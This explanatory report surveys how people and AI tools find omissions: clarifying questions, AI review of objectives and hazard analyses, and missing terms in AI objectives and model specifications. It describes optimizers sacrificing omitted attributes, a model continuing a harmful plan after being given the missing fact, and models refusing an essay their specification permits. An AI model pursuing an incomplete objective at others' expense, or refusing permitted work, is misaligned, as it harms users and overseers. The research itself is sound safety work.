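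In the case of the sales figures, suppose the assistant imagines four things the manager might want:

| Intention | Probability |
|---|---|
| Calendar quarter, as a spreadsheet | 40% |
| Calendar quarter, as a chart | 40% |
| Financial quarter, as a spreadsheet | 10% |
| Financial quarter, as a chart | 10% |

The entropy of this list is 1.72 bits. The assistant is considering two questions.

| Question | Possible answers | Uncertainty left after either answer | Expected gain |
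|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or financial quarter? | Calendar (80%), financial (20%) | 1.00 bit | 0.72 bits |
| Spreadsheet or chart? | Spreadsheet (50%), chart (50%) | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bit |

Under this rule, the assistant asks about the format because it is already fairly sure about the quarter. Most managers would rather it asked about the quarter, since the wrong quarter is a much worse mistake than the wrong format, but information gain doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be.

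Decision theorists correct this by calculating the value of information. Suppose fixing the wrong quarter takes 100 minutes and fixing the wrong format takes 10. Guessing "calendar" then loses 20 minutes on average (20% of 100) and guessing "spreadsheet" loses 5 (50% of 10), so asking about the quarter saves four times as much time as asking about the format.

### Training models to ask

Calculating the gain exactly would require a list of every goal a user might have and every answer they might give. Deng and colleagues avoid this by using training tasks in which they know the user's true goal. They measure how probable the model finds the text of that goal before and after the exchange:

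reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

Each average is taken over the tokens (words or parts of words) in the goal. A question gets a positive reward if the exchange makes the true goal look more likely. Not asking gets zero, so the reward favors not asking when a question would only add distraction.

The researchers used this reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a separate customer-service agent. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked more than twice as many questions and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. The gain looks modest, but missing information wasn't the main reason for the failures. Without questions, the agent the researchers examined most closely succeeded in 15.4% of tasks. Its success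 rate rose to 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and to only 18% with the user's full instructions.

A model also has to learn when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used questions such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", which doesn't specify a year, about a table covering both 2018 and 2019. They combined a similar information-gain reward with a second reward that gave the model a bonus for asking when a question was ambiguous and a penalty for ignoring the ambiguity or asking when the question was clear. After ordinary training on examples, their model never asked, and its answers scored 0.58 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones. With both rewards, it scored 0.80.

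The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, about three-fifths of the model's requests were unnecessary, which could soon annoy users.

A relevant question doesn't help if the user can't answer it. A user reporting a software bug can usually share an error message but may not know in what order the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from bug reports and had models question a simulated user before an agent tried to fix the code. They trained a small model to prefer questions that users could answer and that mattered for the fix, and to avoid redundant or generic ones.

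| Who asks | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than with no questions. The full reports contained answers to only about 37% of the questions from either GPT-5 or the trained model. A real user may know more than the report contains, or less.

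### Intentions that the model hasn't imagined

Information gain ranks questions by how well they separate the possibilities the assistant is already considering. Suppose the manager also doesn't want two contractors on the team's mailing list to see the figures until the company announces its results. None of the four intentions includes this, so a question scores no higher for revealing it. The assistant could establish the right quarter and format and then send confidential figures to the contractors.

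An open question, such as "Is there anyone who shouldn't see this?" or simply "Is there anything I should avoid?", might prompt the manager to mention the contractors. But the assistant can't calculate the gain from an answer it hasn't imagined. Training can also discourage open questions if the simulated user volunteers less than a real person might. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user reveal information only in response to specific, relevant questions, so that the model wouldn't be rewarded for vague ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, the simulated user answered a request for "more context" by repeating the question.

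All three training methods also have the same limit as a deletion test, because they reward a model only for recovering something the researchers already knew. The model can learn which gaps are common in customer service or bug reports, and it may apply what it learns to new cases. A longer list of topics to ask about, like the long template in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment, would probably help the model look for more gaps, but only on the listed topics.

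### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users make questioning look easier than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the customer-service benchmark that Deng and colleagues used. The simulated users tended to give all their information at the start and seldom showed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to object. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 for resemblance to human users, compared with 93 for one group of people measured against the others.

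Even those people were playing a part, and they could answer questions by looking at a written description of what their customer wanted. Someone who has never thought about the contractors has no such answer to look up.

Other comparisons also found that simulated users behave differently from real ones. When a language model played a search user in *AutoSim* (2026), it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and new prompts didn't make its behaviour realistic. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) describes a simulated user that corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. It also cites earlier findings that simulated users are less likely than real ones to leave a conversation, so a test with such users can easily underestimate how much a tedious question puts people off. Jin and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 33 interviews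 with real users. It revealed a requirement in 8% of cases where the person hadn't, and withheld one in 13% of cases where the person had revealed it. The match is reasonably close, but the check covered answers to human interviewers on only two projects.

Real users may also behave differently after answering a question. In November 2026, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock and having it fitted within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, including whether they would rather fit the lock themselves. Everyone then received three recommendations, each for a different decision, and two of these broke a requirement stated in the task.

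People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, if the assistant had asked who should fit the lock, they were more likely to overlook a fitting date that was too late.

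The faults violated written requirements, and people could have found them by rereading the task. Omissions are harder to notice, so less checking could matter even more for them, though the experiment didn't test this. Some of the effect may also come from the recommendations, because only the people who had answered questions received ones that matched their preferences.

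## Can AI reviewers find missing objectives and hazards in plans?

Language models can suggest objectives and hazards that people have left out of a plan, but the lists they write on their own also miss important ones. In the most detailed test of objectives, a small model from 2024 wrote individually sensible objectives for six real decisions, but its lists had a median completeness score of 2.75 out of 7. Teams that used a model while listing a product's risks named 10% to 20% more than teams without one. When models analysed the hazards of an industrial process by themselves, at most 37% of the scenarios they wrote were valid.

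### Objectives for six real decisions

In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert chose six decisions for which experienced analysts had already published a carefully argued set of objectives. The decisions concerned evacuating large buildings, appraising junior soldiers, supplying the US Department of Defense with energy, planning cybersecurity, designing self-driving cars and choosing which early-stage drugs to develop. For each, they asked GPT-4o mini for a set of objectives twice, first with a one-sentence prompt and then with detailed guidance on what makes a set good. They rated all 12 sets from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author from each original paper checked the ratings.

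Every set of objectives that the researchers scored came from GPT-4o mini, although the press release from the paper's publisher, INFORMS, describes a comparison of four models with experts (*Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, 2025). As a check, the researchers ran some of the prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2. They found broadly the same strengths and weaknesses, but Gemini's lists were shorter.

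| Property | Median score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 |
| Controllable (the decision can affect it) | 5 |
| Measurable | 5 |
| Operational (people can get the information they need to assess it) | 5 |
| Essential (it belongs in this decision) | 3 |
| Nonredundant (the set counts nothing twice) | 3 |
| Complete | 2.75 |
| Decomposable (people can judge each objective separately) | 2.75 |
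| Concise | 2 |

Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were poor. Nearly every set had 20 objectives, many of which mattered only as a means to something else. For example, "minimize response time" matters for a self-driving car because it helps prevent crashes, so a list with both response time and safety counts the same benefit twice. The detailed guidance included an instruction to leave such objectives out, but the model largely failed to follow it.

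The omissions were more serious. Both of the model's lists for evacuating a building left out the danger to rescuers, the effect on friends and relatives, and the disruption to the property's operations. The lists scored 1.5 for completeness. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original analysis, still thought both were "better than most individuals could create", though not good enough for a serious decision. His view is believable, given how much students left out in his own experiments with Bond and Carlson. The model's lists for self-driving cars left out both speed and comfort.

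The model did much better on defence energy, scoring 6 and 5.5 for completeness. The original analysts had taken those objectives from public documents, and Simon and Siebert suspect that the model had seen them too. If so, the high scores have the same weakness as a deletion test on a public specification.

### Better prompts and shorter lists

The detailed guidance made little difference. It improved 15 of the 54 scores, mostly by half a point, and lowered six. The researchers then tried two more techniques on the cybersecurity and drug decisions. The first was a step-by-step prompt listing nine ways to think up objectives, such as writing a wish list for an ideal option. In the second, an expert pointed out weaknesses in the model's first list, without saying how to fix them, and asked for a revision.

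| Decision and property | Detailed guidance | With step-by-step prompt | With critique and revision | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: complete | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity: nonredundant | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity: concise | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Drugs: complete | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Drugs: nonredundant | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Drugs: concise | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

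With both techniques, the model cut each list to six objectives. The lists became much tidier, but completeness rose by one point for cybersecurity and fell by half a point for drugs. A tidy list of six could mislead readers more than an untidy list of 20, because people seldom notice what is missing from a tidy arrangement, as Slovic and colleagues found with their fault tree. Critique and revision also needs an expert in decision analysis, and most people who ask a chatbot for objectives don't have one.

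GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current assistant would write.

### What a model adds to a person's list

A model's list can help even if it is incomplete. Suppose a manager has listed half of the goals that matter, and a model also lists half of them. Together the lists should cover about 75% of the goals if they are unrelated, but the manager gains nothing if they contain the same goals. Simon and Siebert's ratings don't show which case applies, because they compare the model with experts rather than with the person who would use its list.

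The paper does give one example of a useful addition. For the defence energy decision, the researchers made up a list like one a person might write. It mentioned harm to personnel from an attack on energy infrastructure, but not the security of the energy supply itself. The model suggested protecting the supply "against hostile interference", and the researchers kept this suggestion. However, they didn't intend their own list to be good, so the example can't show how often a model would help.

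*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) compared real teams with and without a model in ten workshops, with 54 people in total. Each team listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion and four a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams could ask GPT-4.1 for hints, further ideas or related incidents.

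| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 | +134% |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 | +20% |
| Chatbot: ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | +44% |
| Kidneys: benefits | 33 | 27 | +22% |
| Kidneys: risks | 46 | 42 | +10% |
| Kidneys: ways to reduce risks | 59 | 29 | +103% |

The paper reports that AI led to 22% more items for the kidney system, but that figure matches the increase in benefits alone. The increase across all items was 41%. For both products, the number of risks rose least, which matters because an overlooked risk is usually worse than an overlooked benefit.

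Outside raters judged the chatbot risks from teams with AI slightly more plausible and more severe than those from teams without it. For the kidney system, they saw no reliable difference in plausibility or severity. The model's suggestions mostly concerned what an AI model can do, while people more often thought of slow effects on society. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the model, so the teams can't have relied on it heavily.

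With only three teams per condition for the chatbot and two for the kidney system, one talkative group could account for much of the difference. Nobody compared the lists with a fuller one, so we don't know what the teams still missed. People who used AI to discuss the chatbot listed more risks, but they felt less anxious about it and were more willing to recommend it to friends. One participant said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

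Risks that depend on local details seem harder for a model to find. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (Caraeni, Shick and Lan, 2026), three teams of six at a digital agency built the same web page for a client. One team followed a plan written entirely by Claude Sonnet 4.6, one planned without AI, and one reviewed a plan by Claude and then had to look for risks it had missed. Before work began, Claude alone listed 4 risks, the team without AI listed 11, and the team that reviewed Claude's plan listed 13.

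Seven problems that Claude hadn't listed came up while the first team was working. The worst was a clash between the styling framework Claude had chosen and the component library the client had specified, which took up 7.2 hours. The team without AI had foreseen this and set aside an hour and a half to check. The team that reviewed Claude's plan found old styling code hidden in the client's template, a risk that was on neither of the other lists.

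Caraeni and colleagues attribute Claude's misses to its training data, but they didn't test this explanation. They also had only one team per condition, so two extra risks could easily reflect who was on the team. And they designed the combined procedure after seeing how the other two teams had done.

There is even less evidence about AI-assisted premortems. In *Adaptive Planning*, Veinott and Lehman (2024) compared the reasons students and GPT-4 gave why the same plan might fail. They describe this qualitative comparison as a first step. It can show how the reasons differ, but not whether a team that has finished its own premortem would learn anything from GPT-4's.

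### Reviewing research plans

*UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that looks for gaps in draft study plans. The tool invents 50 participants from varied backgrounds, has a language model answer the study's questions as each of them, and records the model's reasoning. A second model reads these records and reports errors in the questions, as well as "missed opportunities", which are things the study doesn't measure but perhaps should.

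One plan was for a survey of women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia. The survey included a question about whether a wife could use her husband's phone, but many of the women were widowed or had never married. The tool suggested recording who controlled the phone, since that could be a brother, son or nephew. The researcher strongly agreed and changed the survey.

Twelve researchers tried the tool on their own plans. They reviewed 440 of its criticisms and used 58% of them in a revision. They lowered the severity rating on 199 and raised it on 51, so the tool tended to overstate their severity. The study had no control group, and people can accept a suggestion in a test session without needing it.

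The stronger evidence comes from the few researchers who had already run a pilot study, held interviews or begun their fieldwork. The tool raised some of the problems they had since discovered themselves, and one of them asked, "wait, do you have my data". A similar test would suit spacecraft specifications, checking whether a tool raises omissions that people discovered later. But Hazra and colleagues report these cases as anecdotes and don't count the discovered problems that the tool failed to raise.

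It's unclear how much the invented participants contributed. On a survey about misinformation, the full tool reported 20 missed opportunities, compared with 10 from Claude Opus 4.6 when it only read the plan. Four of the authors rated the two sets, and the difference in average quality could be due to chance. The full tool also used a newer Claude model to write its criticisms, which may explain some of the extra ones. The researchers also paid six people to take the survey and criticize it, and none of them reported a missed opportunity.

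In a survey reported in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), 65.3% of authors who received AI feedback on their papers thought it raised, at least to some extent, points that people had overlooked or underemphasized. One mentioned data privacy, which the human reviewers had missed. Others found the feedback too vague to act on.

### Critics and missing answers

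Hazra's tool writes its criticisms with a critic model, a language model that reviews a piece of work and reports its flaws. OpenAI trained early critics to review summaries and computer code. Critics are much better at spotting a wrong item than a missing one, even in a very simple list.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests this with 240 answer keys, each a list of the words that fit a dictionary definition. The researchers either added two wrong words to a key or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to repair it. They also included complete keys to count false alarms.

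| Critic | Wrong words caught | Deleted words restored | Wrong additions to each complete key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored the most words, but it also suggested far more that didn't belong. If it adds as many wrong words to an incomplete key as to a complete one, only about one in eight of its additions is right, though a few of the "wrong" words may be good answers that the dictionary lacks. These models are old, but a frontier model that could see the full pool of candidate words was also worse at finding omissions than at finding wrong words, after the researchers allowed for false alarms. Fox and colleagues found the same imbalance in AI judges of clinical notes, and had more success when the judge looked for specific facts.

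### Hazard analysis

STPA should suit language models because its guide words replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions about each control action. But early attempts went badly. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of workshop slides, ChatGPT couldn't state a single hazard that met the method's definition. STPA requires a hazard to be an unsafe state of the whole system, but ChatGPT kept describing faults in components, such as a satellite's processor failing to carry out commands. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini, working alone, reasoned about the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers.

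*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models complete STPA tasks. The models worked from analyses that engineers and researchers had built, and continuing a sound analysis may be easier than starting one.

Many of the hazards that models suggest are spurious or need correction. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an experiment in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 had written. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a related method, the hazard and operability (HAZOP) study. In such a study, engineers work through a plant's piping diagram and ask what would happen if, say, the flow were too high. The models' worksheets closely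 resembled one by experts, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, depending on the model.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues try to prevent omissions by having software control the procedure. Their program creates an empty slot for each combination of a control action and one of STPA's four types of unsafe action. The model must fill every slot by either describing a danger or explaining why none applies, so it can't skip a combination. But the model also draws up the list of controllers and actions, and an action missing from that list gets no slots.

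Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, then checked for 29 safety principles by searching the text for key phrases. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26, while a weaker pair of models covered 15, so better models helped even with the same slots. On conventional systems, the tool listed 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system, all of which an engineer would have to read.

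A model can also name a danger and then dismiss it, as JPL's experts did with the lander's false touchdown signal. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the 3,000 car-industry cases they had collected. In every case the malfunction was a car driving with force nobody had asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby varied. The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but they were much worse at explaining how the danger arose in the particular situation. No model scored above 0.20 out of 1 for these explanations, often because they left out an important detail.

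The models then had to rate each case, and the ratings determined how strict the safety requirements should be. When the models saw three worked examples, they wrongly put 15% of the hazardous cases in the class that needs no special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues also told them to reason step by step, the share rose to 41%. Because the models were given the malfunction, the test doesn't measure whether they can find hazards that nobody has mentioned.

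Comparing a model's output with an expert analysis has the same drawback as a deletion test, because a real hazard that the experts overlooked may be counted as an error. Neither Lee's similarity scores nor the share of valid scenarios measures how many valid scenarios were new to the experts, which is the most useful number for a safety engineer deciding whether to use an AI reviewer.

### Who should make the first list

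Siddique argues that an AI draft can make an analysis worse than one the engineer did alone. The draft shapes what the engineer counts as a hazard, and checking it takes time the engineer could have spent looking for other hazards. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job. In Siddique's theory, these four effects multiply together.

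A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an engineer finds a share h of the hazards, a model finds a share m, and what one finds is unrelated to what the other finds. Together they find:

1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)

If the engineer finds 60% and the model 40%, they find 76% between them when they work separately. Suppose instead that the engineer reads the model's draft first, and each of the four effects reduces the engineer's share by 15%. That share falls from 60% to 31%, and the pair find 59%, slightly less than the engineer would have found alone.

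Nobody has measured these reductions, and Siddique's figure of 60% to 70% for the time engineers spend checking a draft is an estimate. Caraeni's best result came from a team that started with an AI draft, although its members were told to find what it lacked. Still, Simon and Siebert also advise people to brainstorm before looking at a model's list, and several people in Govers's workshops preferred to do so.

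This order also lets researchers measure what the model adds. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 people chose an AI product and drew their own picture of its risks before a tool recommended any. Researchers could then ask which recommendations people had missed and, a week later, how important those were, much as Bond and colleagues did with their master lists. Adding a few plausible but irrelevant risks would show how readily people accept whatever the model suggests.

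## Can a missing term in an AI system's objective be found before it does harm?

People can sometimes find a missing term in an AI system's objective before it does harm, but only if something reveals it, such as an unfamiliar situation, a correction that the objective doesn't account for, or a question that models trained on the same written rules answer differently. Omissions matter more in an AI system's objective than in most specifications, because a system that pursues an incomplete objective hard enough tends to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Finding the gap may not be enough to prevent harm. In a 2026 experiment, a model continued with a harmful plan after researchers supplied the fact it lacked.

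### Why a stronger optimizer makes an omission worse

An objective is the part of a specification that an AI system tries to maximize, often a formula called a reward function. Suppose a program divides 10 hours of a clinic's time between seeing new patients (a hours) and following up with old ones (b hours). Each extra hour on either does less good than the one before, so let the true value of a schedule be √a + √b. The clinic forgot to include follow-up in the objective, so the program maximizes √a.

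| Hours (a, b) | Stated objective, √a | True value, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| (3, 7) | 1.73 | 4.38 |
| (5, 5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| (7, 3) | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The best schedule is five hours of each, worth 4.47. The program ends with no follow-up at all, worth 3.16, or 29% less. If the clinic starts with one hour of new appointments and nine of follow-up, the program's first changes are improvements, so anyone who checked the results early would think the objective was fine. Most of the harm comes from moving the last hour of follow-up, which raises the stated objective by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84. A weaker optimizer that stopped before moving that hour would leave the clinic better off.

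*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that something like this happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, a person's true utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum, and a constraint limits how high they can all be at once. The system maximizes an objective that includes only some of the attributes, subject to that constraint.

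If the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower one of them slightly, put the freed resources toward something the objective mentions, and score higher, so it wouldn't have settled.

Their stronger theorem is that true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes, if two conditions hold. First, for every level u, the feasible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. The clinic doesn't meet the second condition, because it can't spend less than zero hours on follow-up, so its loss stops at 1.31. If b were the clinic's savings, which can turn into debt,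 and each pound of debt did more harm than the last, the loss would have no limit.

This result depends on several assumptions. One is the shared limit, since follow-up wouldn't suffer if the extra hours for new patients didn't have to be taken from it. Another is diminishing returns. With a true value of a + b, the schedules (5, 5) and (10, 0) would be equally good. The model also assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the rest. In a real clinic, patients who get no follow-up may come back as emergencies and take up appointments, so a program that planned far enough ahead would keep some follow-up in order to maximize √a. An omission probably does the most damage when nothing in the objective depends on what was omitted.

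Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the objective because these are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this objective, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls with every other pair of attributes too, so the designers couldn't have prevented this by choosing a better pair.

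One of the two remedies the paper considers is to have the system leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the objective would then be a real gain, but the system would have to avoid side effects on a large set of things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for people to replace the objective at regular intervals. From (1, 9), an extra hour does more good for new patients, so the clinic could state √a as the objective, check after each hour moved, and stop the program at (5, 5). This reliably helps if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if people recognize at each check which attributes now matter most. The proof therefore covers terms that people know about but can't fit into one objective, but not terms they still fail to notice when they look at the results.

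### Treating the stated objective as evidence

In an older line of research, the system treats its own objective as possibly wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works well on maps of dirt and grass, but she never thought of lava. The function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that encounters lava may drive straight into it.

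In inverse reward design, the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the one the designer intended. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. In simplified notation:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training, and β measures how good the robot expects the designer to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the stated one. Since the training maps had no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava heavily fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it, so the robot has to treat both as possible.

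Suppose the direct route crosses one square of lava, while a detour adds three steps, each with a 1-point penalty. If lava is harmless, the direct route is 3 points better. If lava has a 10-point penalty, the direct route is 7 points worse. The robot plans for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, robots using inverse reward design drove into it much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robots had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as "target", an error much like the confident ones that Lakkaraju and colleagues looked for. For the robots using inverse reward design, the inference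 was harder because the designer's reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

The method detects situations unlike those the designer had in mind. It doesn't distinguish good differences from bad ones, so a robot that avoids lava will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It can also make matters worse if the thing the designer left out was present during training. If the training maps had contained lava and the designer had forgotten to penalize it, the robot would take her apparent indifference as evidence that lava is fine. Many of the goals that the students in Bond and colleagues' study left out concerned things just as familiar.

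Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask designers follow-up questions. Two papers developed the method the following year. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumed that the designer knows the true reward at least implicitly, which rules out terms that nobody knows about. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had designers write a separate reward for each environment, which made their work easier and gave better results overall.

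The state in which people have left the world is also evidence of what they want. If a robot finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy floor, people must have been walking around it, so they would probably want the robot to do the same. The robot can learn preferences this way that nobody thought to state, but only about things that would look different if people hadn't taken care of them. It can't learn about a danger no one has met, and it may preserve a mess that people haven't got round to clearing up.

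### Corrections that fit nothing the robot knows

People can also correct a robot while it works. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a cup of coffee over a laptop, and the owner pushes the arm aside. The robot's reward function has terms for path length and cup height, but none for laptops. A simple learning method adjusts whichever of the existing terms the push changed, so this robot might infer that its owner likes long paths. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), the roboticist Andreea Bobu and colleagues found that robots that learned from every correction in this way learned many things nobody had meant to teach them.

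Their robot first estimates how well the terms it knows explain the push. Imagine that only two routes exist and that, on the known terms, the detour scores 2 points less than the direct route. The model of human choice gives the probability that a person would pick the detour:

P(detour) = e^(−2β) / (1 + e^(−2β))

Here β measures how closely the owner's choices follow the known terms. If β is 0, the terms explain nothing, and the probability that the owner picks the detour is 50%. It drops to 12% when β is 1 and 2% when β is 2. The owner picked the detour, which is most likely if β is 0, so the robot lowers its estimate of β. Once the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the owner to teach it a new term, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes.

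The teaching method comes from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). The person guides the arm along a few paths that start over the laptop and lead away from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that starts high and falls along each path, and the robot adds that quantity to its reward function.

This method can find a gap that nobody had thought of, because the owner only has to dislike what the robot is doing. But somebody has to be watching, and the robot has to come close to a visible mistake. Also, a low estimate of β may mean that a term is missing or that the owner pushed clumsily.

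When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the push changes many things at once, so the reason for the correction is hard to work out. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the person instead moves an object, such as a laptop that is in the way. The robot's motion stays the same, so only that object can explain the correction.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps before anything goes wrong. Their robot compares several demonstrations of a task. If people always keep a cup upright but carry it at different heights, they have made the angle clear but not the height, so the robot asks for demonstrations that deal with height. These requests recovered the intended reward significantly better than random ones. However, the height may vary because people don't care about it. The robot can also compare only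 features it already measures, so it would never ask about a laptop if it had no way of representing one.

### Testing rules written in words

Companies now set many of a language model's objectives in ordinary language. They train the model using a document of principles and rules called a model specification, or sometimes a constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such documents by looking for requests on which models disagree.

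The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, a much more detailed list than a typical specification contains. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises 50% savings from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side, since a neutral question is easier to answer safely. This gave them more than 410,000 requests.

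Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They set the threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, the standard deviation when half the models score 2 and half score 5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

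To test whether disagreement indicates a fault in the specification, researchers had three models judge five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. They flagged an answer if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
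| Those with high disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column would rise even if the specification were perfect, because the more the answers differ, the more likely it is that one of them breaks a rule. The last column is better evidence of a flaw in the specification, because when five different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies it. For some of these requests, an instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with a safety rule, so a model would break the instruction by refusing and the safety rule by helping.

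The clearest omission appeared in responses to a request for help building a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models rightly refused, but some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative. The judges found every answer compliant because the specification had no criterion for separating useful refusals from useless ones.

Disagreement between models can't reveal a gap that they all fill in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although their specification tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, the researchers found this case by checking the responses against the specification. If the specification doesn't address a question, that check won't find the problem either. Models trained on much the same text may easily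 share a blind spot.

The results also depend on how the judges interpret the specification. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Among the requests with the most disagreement, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. In one case, the judges disagreed about a science curriculum for home schooling that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge found nothing false in it, while another thought that leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that if a specification doesn't settle such questions, the person or program ranking the answers during training has to settle them, and so has a lot of discretion.

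### Gaps in training rubrics

Developers also train models with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, which is as follows if we leave out criteria that carry penalties:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

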